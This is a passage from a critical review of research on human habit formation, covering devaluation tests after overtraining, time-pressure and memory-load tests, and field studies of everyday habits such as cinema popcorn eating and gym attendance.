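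In the third experiment, a slips-of-action task, each person learned which of two keys to press for each of four symbols, and every symbol led to a different coin. They practised two of the symbols over three days and the other two only on the last day. After an imaginary stock market crash, some coins lost people points instead of earning them. The symbols then appeared for one second each, and people had to respond only to those that led to coins that still earned points. They did about equally well with the symbols they had practised 160 times and those they had practised 32 times. Each person was tested on both sets, so differences between people can't have hidden an effect.

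The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure outside the scanner. In New York, people with one day of training pressed 1,897 times on average and people with three days pressed 8,642 times, well above the roughly 4,550 presses of Adams's long-trained rats. Both groups pressed less for the devalued snack, and by similar amounts. The same happened in Amsterdam, where the averages were 2,105 and 11,407 presses. De Wit and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In both cities, the data were nearly four times as likely if extra training made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence that it had no effect.

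The Amsterdam group added a faster test, in which each fractal stayed on the screen for 0.8 seconds and people had to press only for the snack they still wanted. In each training group, people pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the wanted snack and fewer than 3 times out of 27 for the other. People with three days of training agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to (p = 0.004), but their overall score for automaticity was not reliably higher (p = 0.10). Practice may have made the pressing feel more automatic while leaving it goal-directed.

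### Larger replications

*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports the next, much larger test, which repeated the snack experiment in four laboratories, in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv. The preregistered main analysis included 306 people in five samples. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty were co-authors, so unfamiliarity with the original procedure is unlikely to explain the results.

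Devaluation reduced pressing in all five samples, and the amount of training did not significantly change the reduction in any of them (p = 0.24 to 0.66). Pool and colleagues then combined their results with those of the 2009 experiment and its two earlier replications. The effect of devaluation was 0.54 standard deviations after one day of training and 0.41 after three. The difference is in the direction that habit theory predicts, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

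The original experiment took place in a scanner, which is noisy and can be stressful, and stress may favour habits. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023) therefore used a scanner again in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*. It was a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before the results were known. The published data set covers 62 people who trained for three days and 61 who trained for one, about four times as many as in 2009. Longer training again did not make people less sensitive to devaluation.

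Gera and colleagues also found no link between changes in the putamen and how habitual a person was. The regions that did predict this were mostly those researchers associate with goal-directed control. However, Johri and colleagues later used activity in the posterior putamen to predict how habitual people were in a different task.

### Whether one day was already enough

Many people in both groups in these experiments kept pressing for the devalued snack. In an exploratory analysis that they had not preregistered, Pool and colleagues calculated how much more each person's pressing had fallen for the devalued snack than for the other. A clustering method then divided the 306 people into 94 who had adjusted their pressing and 212 who had adjusted it little or not at all. The second cluster included 101 of the 149 people trained for one day and 111 of the 157 trained for three days.

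Pool and colleagues suggest that most people were already habitual after one day, so two more days of training could hardly make a difference. The average drop in pressing would then come from a goal-directed minority. Gera and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data and drew a similar conclusion. The idea has some support, since the task used an interval schedule and Adams's 1980 rats had quickly become insensitive to devaluation on such a schedule. But a day of training in this task lasted only sixteen minutes, including rests, which seems short for most people to form a habit.

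A second exploratory analysis covered the 199 people who had completed questionnaires about stress, anxiety and impulsivity. Longer training went with less sensitivity to devaluation among those who reported little anxiety and worry (p = 0.006), but not among those who reported a lot. Pool and colleagues propose that anxious people became habitual almost at once. They add that people who volunteer for brain scans tend to be less anxious, which might be why the 2009 experiment found an effect of training and the replications outside the scanner did not. If so, Gera and colleagues should also have found an effect, since they tested people in a scanner, but they did not.

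### Money in place of food

A simpler possibility is that many of the "habitual" people still wanted the snack. Someone full of M&Ms knows that they don't have to eat the ones they earn, and that they may want some tomorrow. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Antonio Vázquez-Millán and colleagues at the University of Málaga tried to rule this out by paying people money. They kept the fractals, the keys and the schedule, but a rewarded press now produced a picture of a diamond or a gold bar, each worth the same amount. After training, participants saw a message that one of the two would now reduce their earnings.

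The analysis included 107 people who had shown in a test that they knew which fractal went with which reward. Of these, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training had no significant effect on sensitivity to devaluation (p = 0.17), as the researchers had predicted when they registered the study. The Bayes factor was 1.62 in favour of no effect, so this result on its own is weak evidence that training makes no difference.

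They had also predicted that the cluster analysis would find a single, goal-directed cluster, but it found two. The 71 people in the larger cluster had clearly adjusted to the devaluation, and most of the 36 in the other had adjusted to some extent. The larger cluster included 40 of the 52 overtrained people but only 31 of the 55 with little training (p = 0.041). If habits had reached full strength after one day, the two proportions should have been about equal, and if overtraining had strengthened habits, the proportion should have been lower among the overtrained people.

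The difference is less convincing than it looks, partly because nobody had predicted it and partly because the clusters depend on a change in presses per second. People who press faster have more room to slow down, and so to appear sensitive, and the overtrained people pressed faster. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same problem with slow pressers. Some people who never pressed for the devalued reward during the test had been put in the "insensitive" cluster, because they had pressed so little beforehand that their rate could hardly fall. The method came from Pool and colleagues, so some of their 212 insensitive people may also have been slow pressers.

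In further analyses that it had not registered, the Málaga group linked apparent habits to weak devaluation. In its own data, people whose ratings of the two rewards differed less after the announcement also changed their pressing less (a rank correlation of 0.32). When the group reanalysed the two earlier data sets, it found that people whose liking for the devalued snack had fallen less relative to the other snack had also adjusted their pressing less (correlations of 0.20 in the data from Pool and colleagues and 0.28 in the data from Gera and colleagues). The drop in people's hunger did not predict their pressing.

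So some of the people who looked habitual were probably pressing for something they still wanted. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. A single rating of pleasantness is a crude measure, and a better one might explain more.

Switching from snacks to money also gave anyone with a real habit a much better reason to suppress it. Pressing for an unwanted snack has almost no downside, as Pool and colleagues acknowledge, whereas pressing for the cursed gold appeared to cost money. The Málaga study had no group that worked for snacks, so it can't separate the effect of a more effective devaluation from that of a stronger motive to stop.

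### Changing what the key does

Molinero and colleagues used contingency degradation instead of changing the reward, in three preregistered experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students. During training, pressing a key in a given second brought coins 60 per cent of the time, and not pressing brought nothing. In the test, pressing still brought coins 60 per cent of the time, but not pressing brought them 90 per cent of the time, so students who kept pressing earned less than they could have.

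Each student practised pressing a different key for each shape on the screen. In the first experiment, students trained on one shape for 24 two-minute blocks over three days and on another for 6. They pressed in about 90 per cent of the available seconds during training. In the test, this fell to 38 per cent for the overtrained shape and 36 per cent for the other. The two later experiments also found almost no difference between the shapes.

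The first experiment did hint at a habit. When the researchers counted only each student's first test, students tested with the overtrained shape seemed to adjust less than those tested with the other shape (p = 0.062). They had not planned this comparison, so they registered it in advance for the third experiment and recruited nearly three times as many students. This time they found no clear difference (p = 0.38). No one has tested the exploratory findings about clusters and stress as directly.

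Some students kept pressing during the test. They tended to be the ones who thought pressing still helped, so their pressing came from a mistaken belief rather than a habit.

### What people know and want

In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) argue that a test for habit is valid only if it is sensitive enough to detect goal-directed control where it exists and targets the outcome that controls the behaviour. They borrowed these conditions from research on learning without awareness, where an experimenter who asks the wrong question can easily mistake conscious learning for unconscious learning.

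De Houwer and colleagues applied the second condition to two earlier studies by de Wit's group, from 2007 and 2013, in which people had seemed to respond out of habit. In three experiments modelled on those studies, De Houwer's group changed the value of different outcomes, or how responding affected those outcomes. The experiments showed that people knew about outcomes that could have been controlling the responses all along.

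The snack experiments are open to the same objection. A person might press to collect as many rewards as possible, to do well in the experiment, or to avoid the boredom of sitting still for three minutes. Making M&Ms unappealing doesn't change any of those goals. This weakens the claim that most people were habitual after one day, which is based on their continued pressing. The objection doesn't explain why the 2009 experiment found a difference between one and three days of training, since both groups could have had such goals.

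Rats are less likely than people to save food for later, and filling them up on one food does seem to reveal an effect of training. In *Habits in Pavlovian learning*, González and de Brugada (2026) gave 56 rats drinks flavoured with vanilla or almond. One flavour always came with sucrose and the other with maltodextrin, another carbohydrate with the same number of calories. Half the rats had three six-hour sessions with each mixture and half had six. The rats then drank some sucrose or some maltodextrin before choosing between the two flavours, now without the carbohydrates. Those that had had three sessions with each mixture drank less of the flavour previously paired with the carbohydrate they had just drunk, but those that had had six did not.

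This is Pavlovian learning, in which one thing predicts another whatever the animal does. González and other colleagues had already reported a similar result with flavours, but they had compared short and long training across separate experiments. The few studies of other kinds of Pavlovian learning had found no sign of habit. Bouton cited this in arguing against the idea that overtrained animals stop thinking about the reward, so his argument now has a possible exception. The rats might also have come to like vanilla or almond for its own sake, which would make their preference independent of sucrose without making it a stimulus-response habit. The experiment suggests that satiety can work as a test of overtraining, but it involved rats and no lever, so it doesn't show that the test works in humans.

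### Why practice has made so little difference

Three days of training may be too short to form a habit. Measured by presses or rewards, people had about as much training as Adams's rats or more, but they had it in fewer days, and the number of sessions best separated Adams's habitual rats from the others. De Wit and colleagues cite a study of everyday behaviour in which habits took an average of 66 days to form. Molinero and colleagues doubt that more training would have changed their results, partly because their students' response rates had levelled off after three blocks. This levelling off isn't strong evidence, because in the Perez and Dickinson model a rat's pressing also levels off while control is still shifting from goal-directed to habitual.

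The design of the snack task may matter as much as its length. Its two keys earn two snacks, and rats with two actions and two foods usually stay goal-directed. Bar Or and Klavir found that rodents can form habits despite this when signals indicate the correct response, and the snack task has such signals. But it also switches between the keys every 20 or 40 seconds, which repeatedly interrupts any routine. De Wit and colleagues recommend trying a single response for a single reward, within a more demanding task that keeps people from thinking too much about the response.

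Daily reminders may have protected goal-directed control in the replications. The New York and Amsterdam experimenters told people every day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. De Wit and colleagues learned from Tricomi that people in the 2009 study had heard this only on the first day. The one-day group had therefore heard it shortly before the test, and the three-day group two days earlier. The original groups might also have differed because one had heard the instruction more recently, rather than because of how much they had practiced. De Wit and colleagues suspect that the difference in procedure is minor, but an experiment could easily check by giving everyone the same training and varying only when they hear the instruction.

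A large snack just before the test might disturb a habit. Bouton's rats went back to goal-directed control after an unexpected meal, and a bowl of M&Ms is unusual in the middle of an experiment. But people who worked for money, coins or relief from shocks ate nothing before their tests and were no more habitual after longer training, so snacks can't be the main reason overtraining failed to produce habits.

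The ceiling explanation has the least support. It requires habits to reach full strength within sixteen minutes, even though both groups still pressed less, on average, for the snack they had filled up on. It also rests on clusters that partly reflect how fast people press. A group with only two or three minutes of training would be a fair test, because the explanation implies that this group should be clearly more goal-directed than one with a full day of training.

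Strong executive control, the ability to hold back a response that conflicts with a current aim, is harder to rule out as an explanation. On this account, practice builds stimulus-response associations in people, but someone with time to think can override them. In the free-operant test, people can take as long as they want. In the Amsterdam tests they had about a second, which may still have been enough. When experimenters force people to respond faster than that, longer practice produces more habitual errors. In all the tests described here, people also only had to stop responding, which may be easier than replacing an old response with a new one.

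Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) fits this account. In an earlier version of the shock task, people with OCD did as well as others after brief training, but after longer training they responded more than others to the signal for the disconnected shock. De Wit and colleagues think both groups had probably acquired the same habits, and that people with OCD were less able to override them rather than quicker to form them. If they are right, a healthy volunteer who stops pressing for an unwanted snack may still have the habit, and the standard test cannot detect it.

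## Habits that appear under time pressure

If practice gives people habits that they usually override, a test that limits deliberate control should reveal them. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that experimenters shouldn't expect to see habitual actions in people at all without such a limit.

A short deadline is the simplest form of time pressure. Theories of arbitration by time assume that working out the right response takes longer than recalling a practised one. If so, people who must respond very early should fall back on the practised response, and should do so more often after more practice.

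### Forcing an early response

Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 with four cues, each paired with one of four keys. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* reports that one group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while another practised only until it had learned the pairs, which took about 40 trials. Some people practised for 20 days. Everyone then learned a revised set in which two cues had swapped keys.

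Hardwick and colleagues controlled when participants responded by having them press a key in time with the last of four evenly spaced tones. The cue appeared at an unpredictable moment before that tone, so participants might have a full second to prepare on one trial and only a third of a second on the next.

When time was short, people with four days of practice pressed the old key for a swapped cue more often than people with brief practice. Rafei and colleagues give the critical window as roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds after the cue. With more than 0.6 seconds to prepare, the two groups no longer differed. The well-practised people had clearly learned the new pairs, so a failure to learn them doesn't explain why they pressed the old keys.

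Several laboratories have since found that old responses are common at short preparation times and rare at long ones. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a comparison that matters more for overtraining, between long and short practice on a different task. People switched between two sets of learned behaviours, and those with more practice were more biased towards the practised set when they responded within about 0.5 to 1 second. At 2.5 to 3 seconds the bias had largely gone. If long practice had simply tired people or weakened their self-control, they should have done worse at the later times too. The difference in timing between the two tasks also suggests that the 0.6-second limit on habits is specific to Hardwick's task.

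### Preparing a response and expressing it

Hardwick and colleagues proposed that a cue can trigger the preparation of a habitual response without triggering the response itself. This changes the usual definition of a habit, because a person could then have a habit that never appears in their behaviour.

In their model, the old response becomes ready at a random time after the cue. The new response becomes ready at another random time, usually later, and replaces the old one. If the tone comes when only the old response is ready, the person presses the old key. If neither is ready, the person guesses. Suppose that A is the chance that the old response is ready by the time of the tone and B is the chance that the new one is. Leaving out occasional slips of the finger, and with four keys to guess from,

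chance of pressing the old key = A × (1 − B) + (1 − A) × (1 − B) / 4

The figures below are invented. The last column sets A to 0 throughout, as if practice had left no habit.

| Time since cue | A | B | Old key, with a habit | Old key, without a habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.05 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 seconds | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 seconds | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
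| 0.9 seconds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When people have 0.9 seconds to respond, those with the habit behave exactly like those without it. If the model is right, the experiments with snacks and coins mostly tested people who had this much time.

Practice can increase the number of old responses by creating a habit or by making the old response ready sooner. Hardwick and colleagues concluded that very long practice made the old response ready sooner. This leaves a longer gap before the new response replaces it, so more old responses don't necessarily mean that the habit is harder to override.

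The time needed to prepare the new response also varies. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) applied a model of this kind to tasks in which people had to resist a strong but wrong response, and found that a reward shortened the time they needed to prepare the right one. Two people with the same habit could therefore make different numbers of slips because one cared more about being right.

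### Slower switches

A habit might also slow people down without causing an error. *Measuring habit formation through goal-directed response switching* (Luque, Molinero and colleagues, 2020) looks for this in a game about feeding aliens. Each cookie suits one of two aliens, and feeding it to the right one earns treasure. The experimenters then make one kind of treasure worthless, so people do better by giving some cookies to the other alien. The switch cost is how much longer people take to make this new response than the old one.

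Luque and colleagues found that the switch cost grew with overtraining, time pressure and larger rewards. Unlike Hardwick's test, theirs changed the value of an outcome, not the effect of each key, so it is closer to the devaluation test in rats.

In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with a brain scanner. All participants were in one training group and learned about four cookies, two of which appeared about three and a half times as often as the others. They had 600 milliseconds to respond. They trained online for two days and finished in the scanner on the third. The analysis covered 28 people.

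During training, people responded more accurately and about 45 milliseconds faster to the overtrained cookies than to the others. When they had to switch, their speed and accuracy dropped more for the overtrained cookies than for the others (p < 0.001 for both).

A larger switch cost for overtrained cookies is weaker evidence of a habit than it seems. Suppose people normally take 400 milliseconds to respond to an overtrained cookie and 445 to respond to a less practised one, and that responding after a switch takes 500 for either. The switch costs are then 100 and 55 milliseconds, but only because practice has made the old response faster, not because that response interferes with the new one. Michiels and colleagues argue that losing the benefit of practice is enough to show a habit, even if performance with overtrained cookies doesn't become worse than with the others. They acknowledge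 that animal studies require it to become worse. Hardwick's experiment met that stricter standard, because the well-practised group made more errors than the briefly trained one.

Michiels and colleagues also fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. In the version that fitted best, the speed of the build-up, the height of the threshold, and the time spent on everything other than deciding could all vary with training and devaluation. But different combinations of the three fitted about equally well, so the model can't show whether overtraining made the evidence build up faster or made people more willing to respond on less evidence.

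The scans showed more activity in the posterior putamen for overtrained cookies during training, though only in an analysis restricted to the striatum. People with more of this activity on the left side had larger switch costs (a correlation of 0.48), but the correlation wasn't significant after correction for the more than 25 regions tested. During the switches, the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, was more active for overtrained cookies, but the scans showed no extra activity in the striatum.

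In a second experiment with 25 people, the researchers used magnetic pulses intended to dampen activity in the left premotor cortex. Accuracy improved both in training, when the habitual response is correct, and after devaluation, when it is wrong. If the pulses had specifically weakened habits, they should have helped mainly after devaluation. Better attention would explain the results just as well, and Michiels and colleagues accept that they can't rule it out.

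### Two measures that don't agree

If old-key errors and switch costs both reflect the strength of a person's habits, people who score high on one should score high on the other. Martínez-López and colleagues trained the same people on each task for four days and report that the two scores were unrelated (*Assessing the Validity Evidence for Habit Measures Based on Time Pressure*).

Two measures can fail to correlate simply because they are unreliable. Even if they reflect exactly the same trait, their correlation can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *A systematic review and an internal consistency analysis of behavioral habit measures* (2025) found reliabilities from 0.17 to 0.77 across seven tasks used to study habits. Two measures at the bottom of that range would be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.17, and two at the top at no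 more than about 0.77. But Martínez-López and colleagues found good reliability for both of their measures, so the lack of a correlation is informative.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, compared six tasks, including the alien game, the snack task and a version of the two-step task. They found no evidence that the tasks measured a common tendency, and no link between the tasks and people's reports of their everyday habits. However, choosing an option more often in training made people more likely to keep choosing it, independently of its value. This fits the theory that repetition alone builds habits, but the tendency was largely unrelated to how people responded to devaluation.

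### Adding a second task

Time pressure is only one way to limit deliberate control. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits*, van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues (2022) made half their participants hold other information in mind during the test.

Participants first learned to respond to cues for valuable outcomes and to hold back for cues for worthless ones. The experimenters then made some valuable outcomes worthless and some worthless outcomes valuable. They could compare each cue whose outcome had changed with a cue whose outcome had always had that value. For example, they could compare how often participants responded to cues for devalued outcomes and to cues for outcomes that had never been worth anything. These cues differed only in earlier training, because participants had practised responding to the first kind and holding back for the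 second.

People with the extra load responded more to cues for devalued outcomes, as the researchers had predicted when they registered the study. This is direct evidence about devaluation, since the correct response changed only because the outcome's value did. The effect was specifically a failure to withhold responses. If the load had made people forget which outcomes had changed, they should also have failed to respond when responding was correct.

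The experiment compared people with and without a load, so it doesn't show that longer practice strengthened the responses that the load revealed. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, which introduced this kind of test, found that longer training made responding feel more automatic but didn't make people less flexible.

### Old keys and unwanted outcomes

Hardwick's experiment changed which key was correct without making any outcome less desirable. Eike Buabang and colleagues proposed in 2023 that someone who presses the old key in a hurry may still be trying to press the correct one, but using an outdated rule. This kind of error shows that practice makes a response easy to select, but not that the person would make the response for something they no longer wanted.

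Rafei and colleagues compared the two situations directly. Participants played a character who volunteers for four organisations, and learned whether to phone each one or cycle there. A correct choice earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape. After 1,440 trials over six days, 28 people learned that two organisations now needed the opposite response. Another 29 learned that the character had become bored with one kind of picture, so they should stop responding to the organisations that led to it. Both groups then had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

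The table gives each group's average habit index, where 0 means people adjusted perfectly and 1 means they didn't adjust at all.

| Time to prepare | Changed response | Devalued outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 seconds | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 seconds | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 to 1.1 seconds | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1.1 to 1.4 seconds | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Extra time helped people greatly when the response had changed but hardly at all when the outcome had lost its value. The small improvement after devaluation came mainly from people responding more often for the pictures that still had value. They withheld their response on about 83 per cent of devalued trials in the shortest window and did no better with more time.

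Even a very short deadline may not reveal a habit if holding back is too easy. A person who hasn't yet worked out what to do will probably do nothing, which is correct when the outcome is unwanted. Some apparent habits were also due to weaker knowledge of which organisation led to which picture, which fell from 93 per cent correct to 79 per cent over the training. The experimenters corrected participants' mistakes before the test, but people who had known less still tended to look more habitual.

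Two other experiments support the idea that stopping differs from switching. Rafei and colleagues describe one by Yue Du and Adrian Haith, in which a day of practice produced much stronger signs of habit when people had to switch responses than when they had to withhold one. Practice affected withholding only for pairs that people had known for years, such as A with 1 and B with 2. *Switching Gears* used the same kind of test as van Timmeren's group, but with short and long deadlines in place of a memory load. Rafei and colleagues note that its signs of habit appeared only for outcomes that had gained value, where people had to start responding, and not for devalued ones. The memory load produced the reverse pattern. Perhaps the two methods limit control differently, with a short deadline making people miss responses and a load making it harder to stop them.

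### Judging a habit when control is limited

Supporters of these tests can reply that a habit should be judged when goal-directed control is weak, because otherwise that control also affects behavior. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence that familiar cues trigger habits directly, without first activating a goal. If so, having a habit is separate from acting on it, and the ordinary devaluation test measures both at once. The work on rats gives this reasoning some support. Inactivating infralimbic cortex revealed knowledge about food that overtrained rats weren't using, and a short deadline may likewise reveal a response that people have learned but aren't using.

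It is reasonable to argue that goal-directed control can hide a habit, but this argument could excuse any failure to find one. A defender can say that control hid the habit when people adjust to devaluation, and treat their mistakes under time pressure as evidence of the habit. Comparing long and short practice under the same time limits, as Hardwick did, guards against this problem. Neither Rafei's nor van Timmeren's experiment included that comparison.

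Besides replacing a prepared response late, goal-directed control may also adjust how much a habit influences the response. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 60 people in which the influence of a practised sequence grew with repetition. Even with little time, people suppressed that influence when it conflicted with their current goal and relied on it when the two agreed. Responses made under a deadline therefore don't necessarily reflect habit alone.

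Rafei and colleagues propose an experiment that separately varies whether the outcome or the correct response changes, and whether people must withhold a response or make a different one. A briefly trained group would serve as a comparison. If long practice produced more mistakes for devalued outcomes only when people had to make a different response, the failures described earlier would probably reflect how easy it is to do nothing. If long practice produced more mistakes only when the correct response changed, Hardwick's experiment would be better evidence of practised response selection than of habit in the sense used in rat research.

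## Everyday habits that persist against changed intentions

Few laboratory experiments give people more than a few days of practice, but people repeat some everyday actions for years, so human habits ought to be strongest outside the laboratory. Everyday habits are harder to test because researchers can't decide who practises what and can rarely make an outcome worthless, so researchers mostly rely on other signs of habit.

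### Three ways to measure an everyday habit

One measure of habit combines how often someone has done something with how stable the setting was. Someone who takes the same bus from the same stop every weekday scores high. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* (Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit, 2018) cites an estimate that people repeat almost half of their daily behaviour in stable contexts. Habits are supposed to form under these conditions, but repetition in a stable setting doesn't show that one has formed. The commuter may take the bus because it is still the best way to get to work.

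Researchers also measure habit by asking people how automatic a behaviour feels. The most common questionnaire, the Self-Report Habit Index, has 12 items, including one on whether people do the behaviour without thinking. *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports that 88 per cent of the studies in a large review of health habits used it. Scores on such questionnaires predict behaviour moderately well. *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?* cites a meta-analysis in which habit explained about 20 per cent of the variation in health behaviour.

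However, an action can feel automatic and still depend on its outcome, as pressing for snacks did in de Wit's Amsterdam experiment. People may also misjudge why they act. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes a study in which coffee drinkers reported their tiredness, surroundings and coffee drinking eight times a day for a week. Habit and tiredness had effects of similar size on how much coffee they drank, but the drinkers thought tiredness mattered far more.

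The newest measure uses records of behaviour instead of people's memories. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), Buyalskaya and colleagues treated a habit as behaviour that a computer can predict from its context. For each gym member, they estimated the chance of a visit on a given day as

P(visit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is a feature of the day, such as whether it is a Monday or how long ago the person last went. The researchers fitted the weights, b, separately for each person, using a method that set many of the unhelpful ones to zero. They then tested the predictions on about 15 per cent of that person's records, which they had held back. They treated more accurate predictions as a sign that the person was more habitual.

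Predictable behaviour can still be sensitive to devaluation. Someone who loves a Monday dance class may attend every week but stop as soon as a dull teacher takes over. All three measures identify behaviour that might be habitual, but none involves changing the value of its outcome.

### When intentions change

Psychologists have more often asked whether people do what they intend. In 1998 Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood pooled studies that had measured people's intentions, their past behaviour and what they did later. Past behaviour was a better predictor than intention for actions that people could perform daily or weekly in a stable setting, with standardised weights of about 0.45 and 0.27. Each weight is the number of standard deviations by which predicted behaviour rises when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. Intention was the better predictor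 for actions that people had few chances to perform, in settings that varied.

This fits the idea that habits take over from intentions, but past behaviour also reflects circumstances that stay the same. A person's job, income and friends influenced what they did last month and will probably influence what they do next month, whether or not they have a habit.

Experiments that change intentions avoid part of this problem. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 of them in 2006. On average, the experiments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations relative to a control group and changed behaviour by 0.36. Changes in intention had less effect on behaviour where circumstances favoured habits. Habit can't explain the whole gap, though, since people also forget their plans or find they can't carry them out.

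In a study that Wood and colleagues describe, Rebar and colleagues measured how strongly people intended to exercise each day for two weeks and recorded their movement with a sensor. People with stronger exercise habits moved more than others only on days when their intentions were weak. Habits therefore seem to matter most when people have no firm plan, but this doesn't show that habits override a plan to do something else.

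Slips of action come closer to supporting that stronger claim. After Britain banned smoking in public places, habitual smokers reported starting to light up in pubs, though they presumably knew about the ban and meant to obey it. But a slip that someone notices and corrects within seconds is very different from an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for a whole test session.

### Stale popcorn at the cinema

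A pair of experiments with popcorn is probably the closest anyone has come to a devaluation test of an everyday habit. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) recruited 98 people who were about to see a film at a campus cinema and told them the study was about taste in films. Each got a bottle of water and a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. They watched 15 minutes of trailers, and the experimenters then weighed the leftover popcorn. Another 60 people ate popcorn in a campus meeting room while watching music videos.

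Afterwards, everyone rated the popcorn and said how often they ate popcorn at the cinema, which was the measure of habit. People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 2.72 for stale popcorn and 3.56 for fresh, both below the midpoint.

A second experiment, with 89 people, took place entirely in the cinema. Each box had a handle that kept one hand occupied, so people had to eat with either their usual hand or the other one. Neal and colleagues expected the unfamiliar movement to interrupt the habit.

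The table shows how much less of the box, in percentage points, people ate when the popcorn was stale. The columns give estimates from a statistical model for people whose habit strength was one standard deviation below average, average, and one standard deviation above average.

| Setting | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 30 less | 20 less | 10 less (p = 0.16) |
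| Meeting room | 11 less (p = 0.07) | 17 less | 23 less |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12 less (p = 0.05) | 1 less (p = 0.65) | 9 more (p = 0.13) |
| Cinema, other hand | No difference | 6 less | 13 less (p = 0.06) |

Neal and colleagues reported that people with strong habits ate about 63 per cent of their popcorn in the cinema, whether it was fresh or stale. In a meeting room, or when using their non-dominant hand, they ate less if it was stale. How habit strength changed the effect of staleness depended on the setting in one experiment (p = 0.043) and on the hand used in the other (p = 0.029).

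The results are less clear than that summary. The cinema experiment did find a drop of 10 points, and its margin of error means the true figure could be anywhere from 23 points less to 4 points more. In the second experiment, the crucial drop among people with strong habits who used their other hand just missed significance. People with weak habits should have eaten less stale popcorn than fresh whichever hand they used, but they ate equal amounts of both with their other hand. Neal and colleagues suggest that these people were already eating too little to cut back, which is plausible, but this unexpected result also contributed to the significant interaction.

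The setting might also have mattered for other reasons. The experimenters randomly assigned fresh or stale popcorn, but not the place. People in the meeting room had answered flyers, while those in the cinema had come to see a film. The experimenters didn't assign habits either, so people who often eat popcorn at the cinema may differ from others in ways unrelated to practice.

Eating popcorn also differs from pressing a lever because eating is both the response and the outcome. The amount people ate was the behaviour under test, so only their ratings could show whether staleness had devalued the popcorn. Nor was the test done in extinction, because people tasted the stale popcorn with every mouthful. Adams's overtrained rats pressed less once they were earning the pellets again. If the cinema result is right, the filmgoers were less sensitive to devaluation than those rats, since they kept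 eating popcorn they could taste and disliked.

### How long a habit takes

Phillippa Lally and colleagues ran the best-known study of how fast everyday habits form, published in 2010. As Buyalskaya and colleagues describe it, 82 people each chose something to eat, drink or do as exercise every day and rated how automatic it felt over 12 weeks. The researchers fitted each person's ratings with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, and counted the days until it reached 95 per cent of its final height. They could fit the curve for 62 people, and it fitted well for 39. The median time was 66 days, ranging from 18 to 254. Missing one day made little difference.

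If a person starts from zero and each day of practice closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the plateau, a time of 66 days means closing about 4.4 per cent of that gap each day, and 254 days means about 1.2 per cent. At the slower rate, the person would have been only 63 per cent of the way to the plateau when the study ended after 84 days. The longest times are therefore projections. The Behavioral Scientist's *How Long Does It Take to Form a Habit?* points out that this is true for most of the people who chose exercise, whose median was 91 days.

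Later studies have the same difficulty. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants and rated 11 of the studies at high risk of bias. Only four reported how long habits took to form. In one, the median was 59 days, but only 23 per cent of participants reached the threshold for a habit. In another, students took an average of 106 days to form a habit of stretching in the morning and 154 days in the evening, although the researchers had followed them for only 90 days.

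All these figures are based on how automatic a behaviour felt. Buyalskaya and colleagues instead measured how long people's behaviour took to become about as predictable as it would get. They began with more than 12 million visits by 60,277 members of an American gym chain, and more than 40 million chances for 5,246 hospital workers to wash their hands, recorded by sensors in the workers' badges. According to Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*, the data covered more than 30,000 gym members over four years and more than 3,000 hospital workers over nearly 100 shifts, presumably because the researchers had dropped people with too few records. Going to the gym took about six months on average to become a habit, and hand-washing took a few weeks.

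Hand-washing is simpler than going to the gym, and a hospital worker has many more chances to do it in a day than a gym member has to exercise in a month. But many of the workers must have been washing their hands for years before they got the badges. The researchers assumed that the badges disrupted any existing habit, so a few weeks may be how long people take to get used to being monitored.

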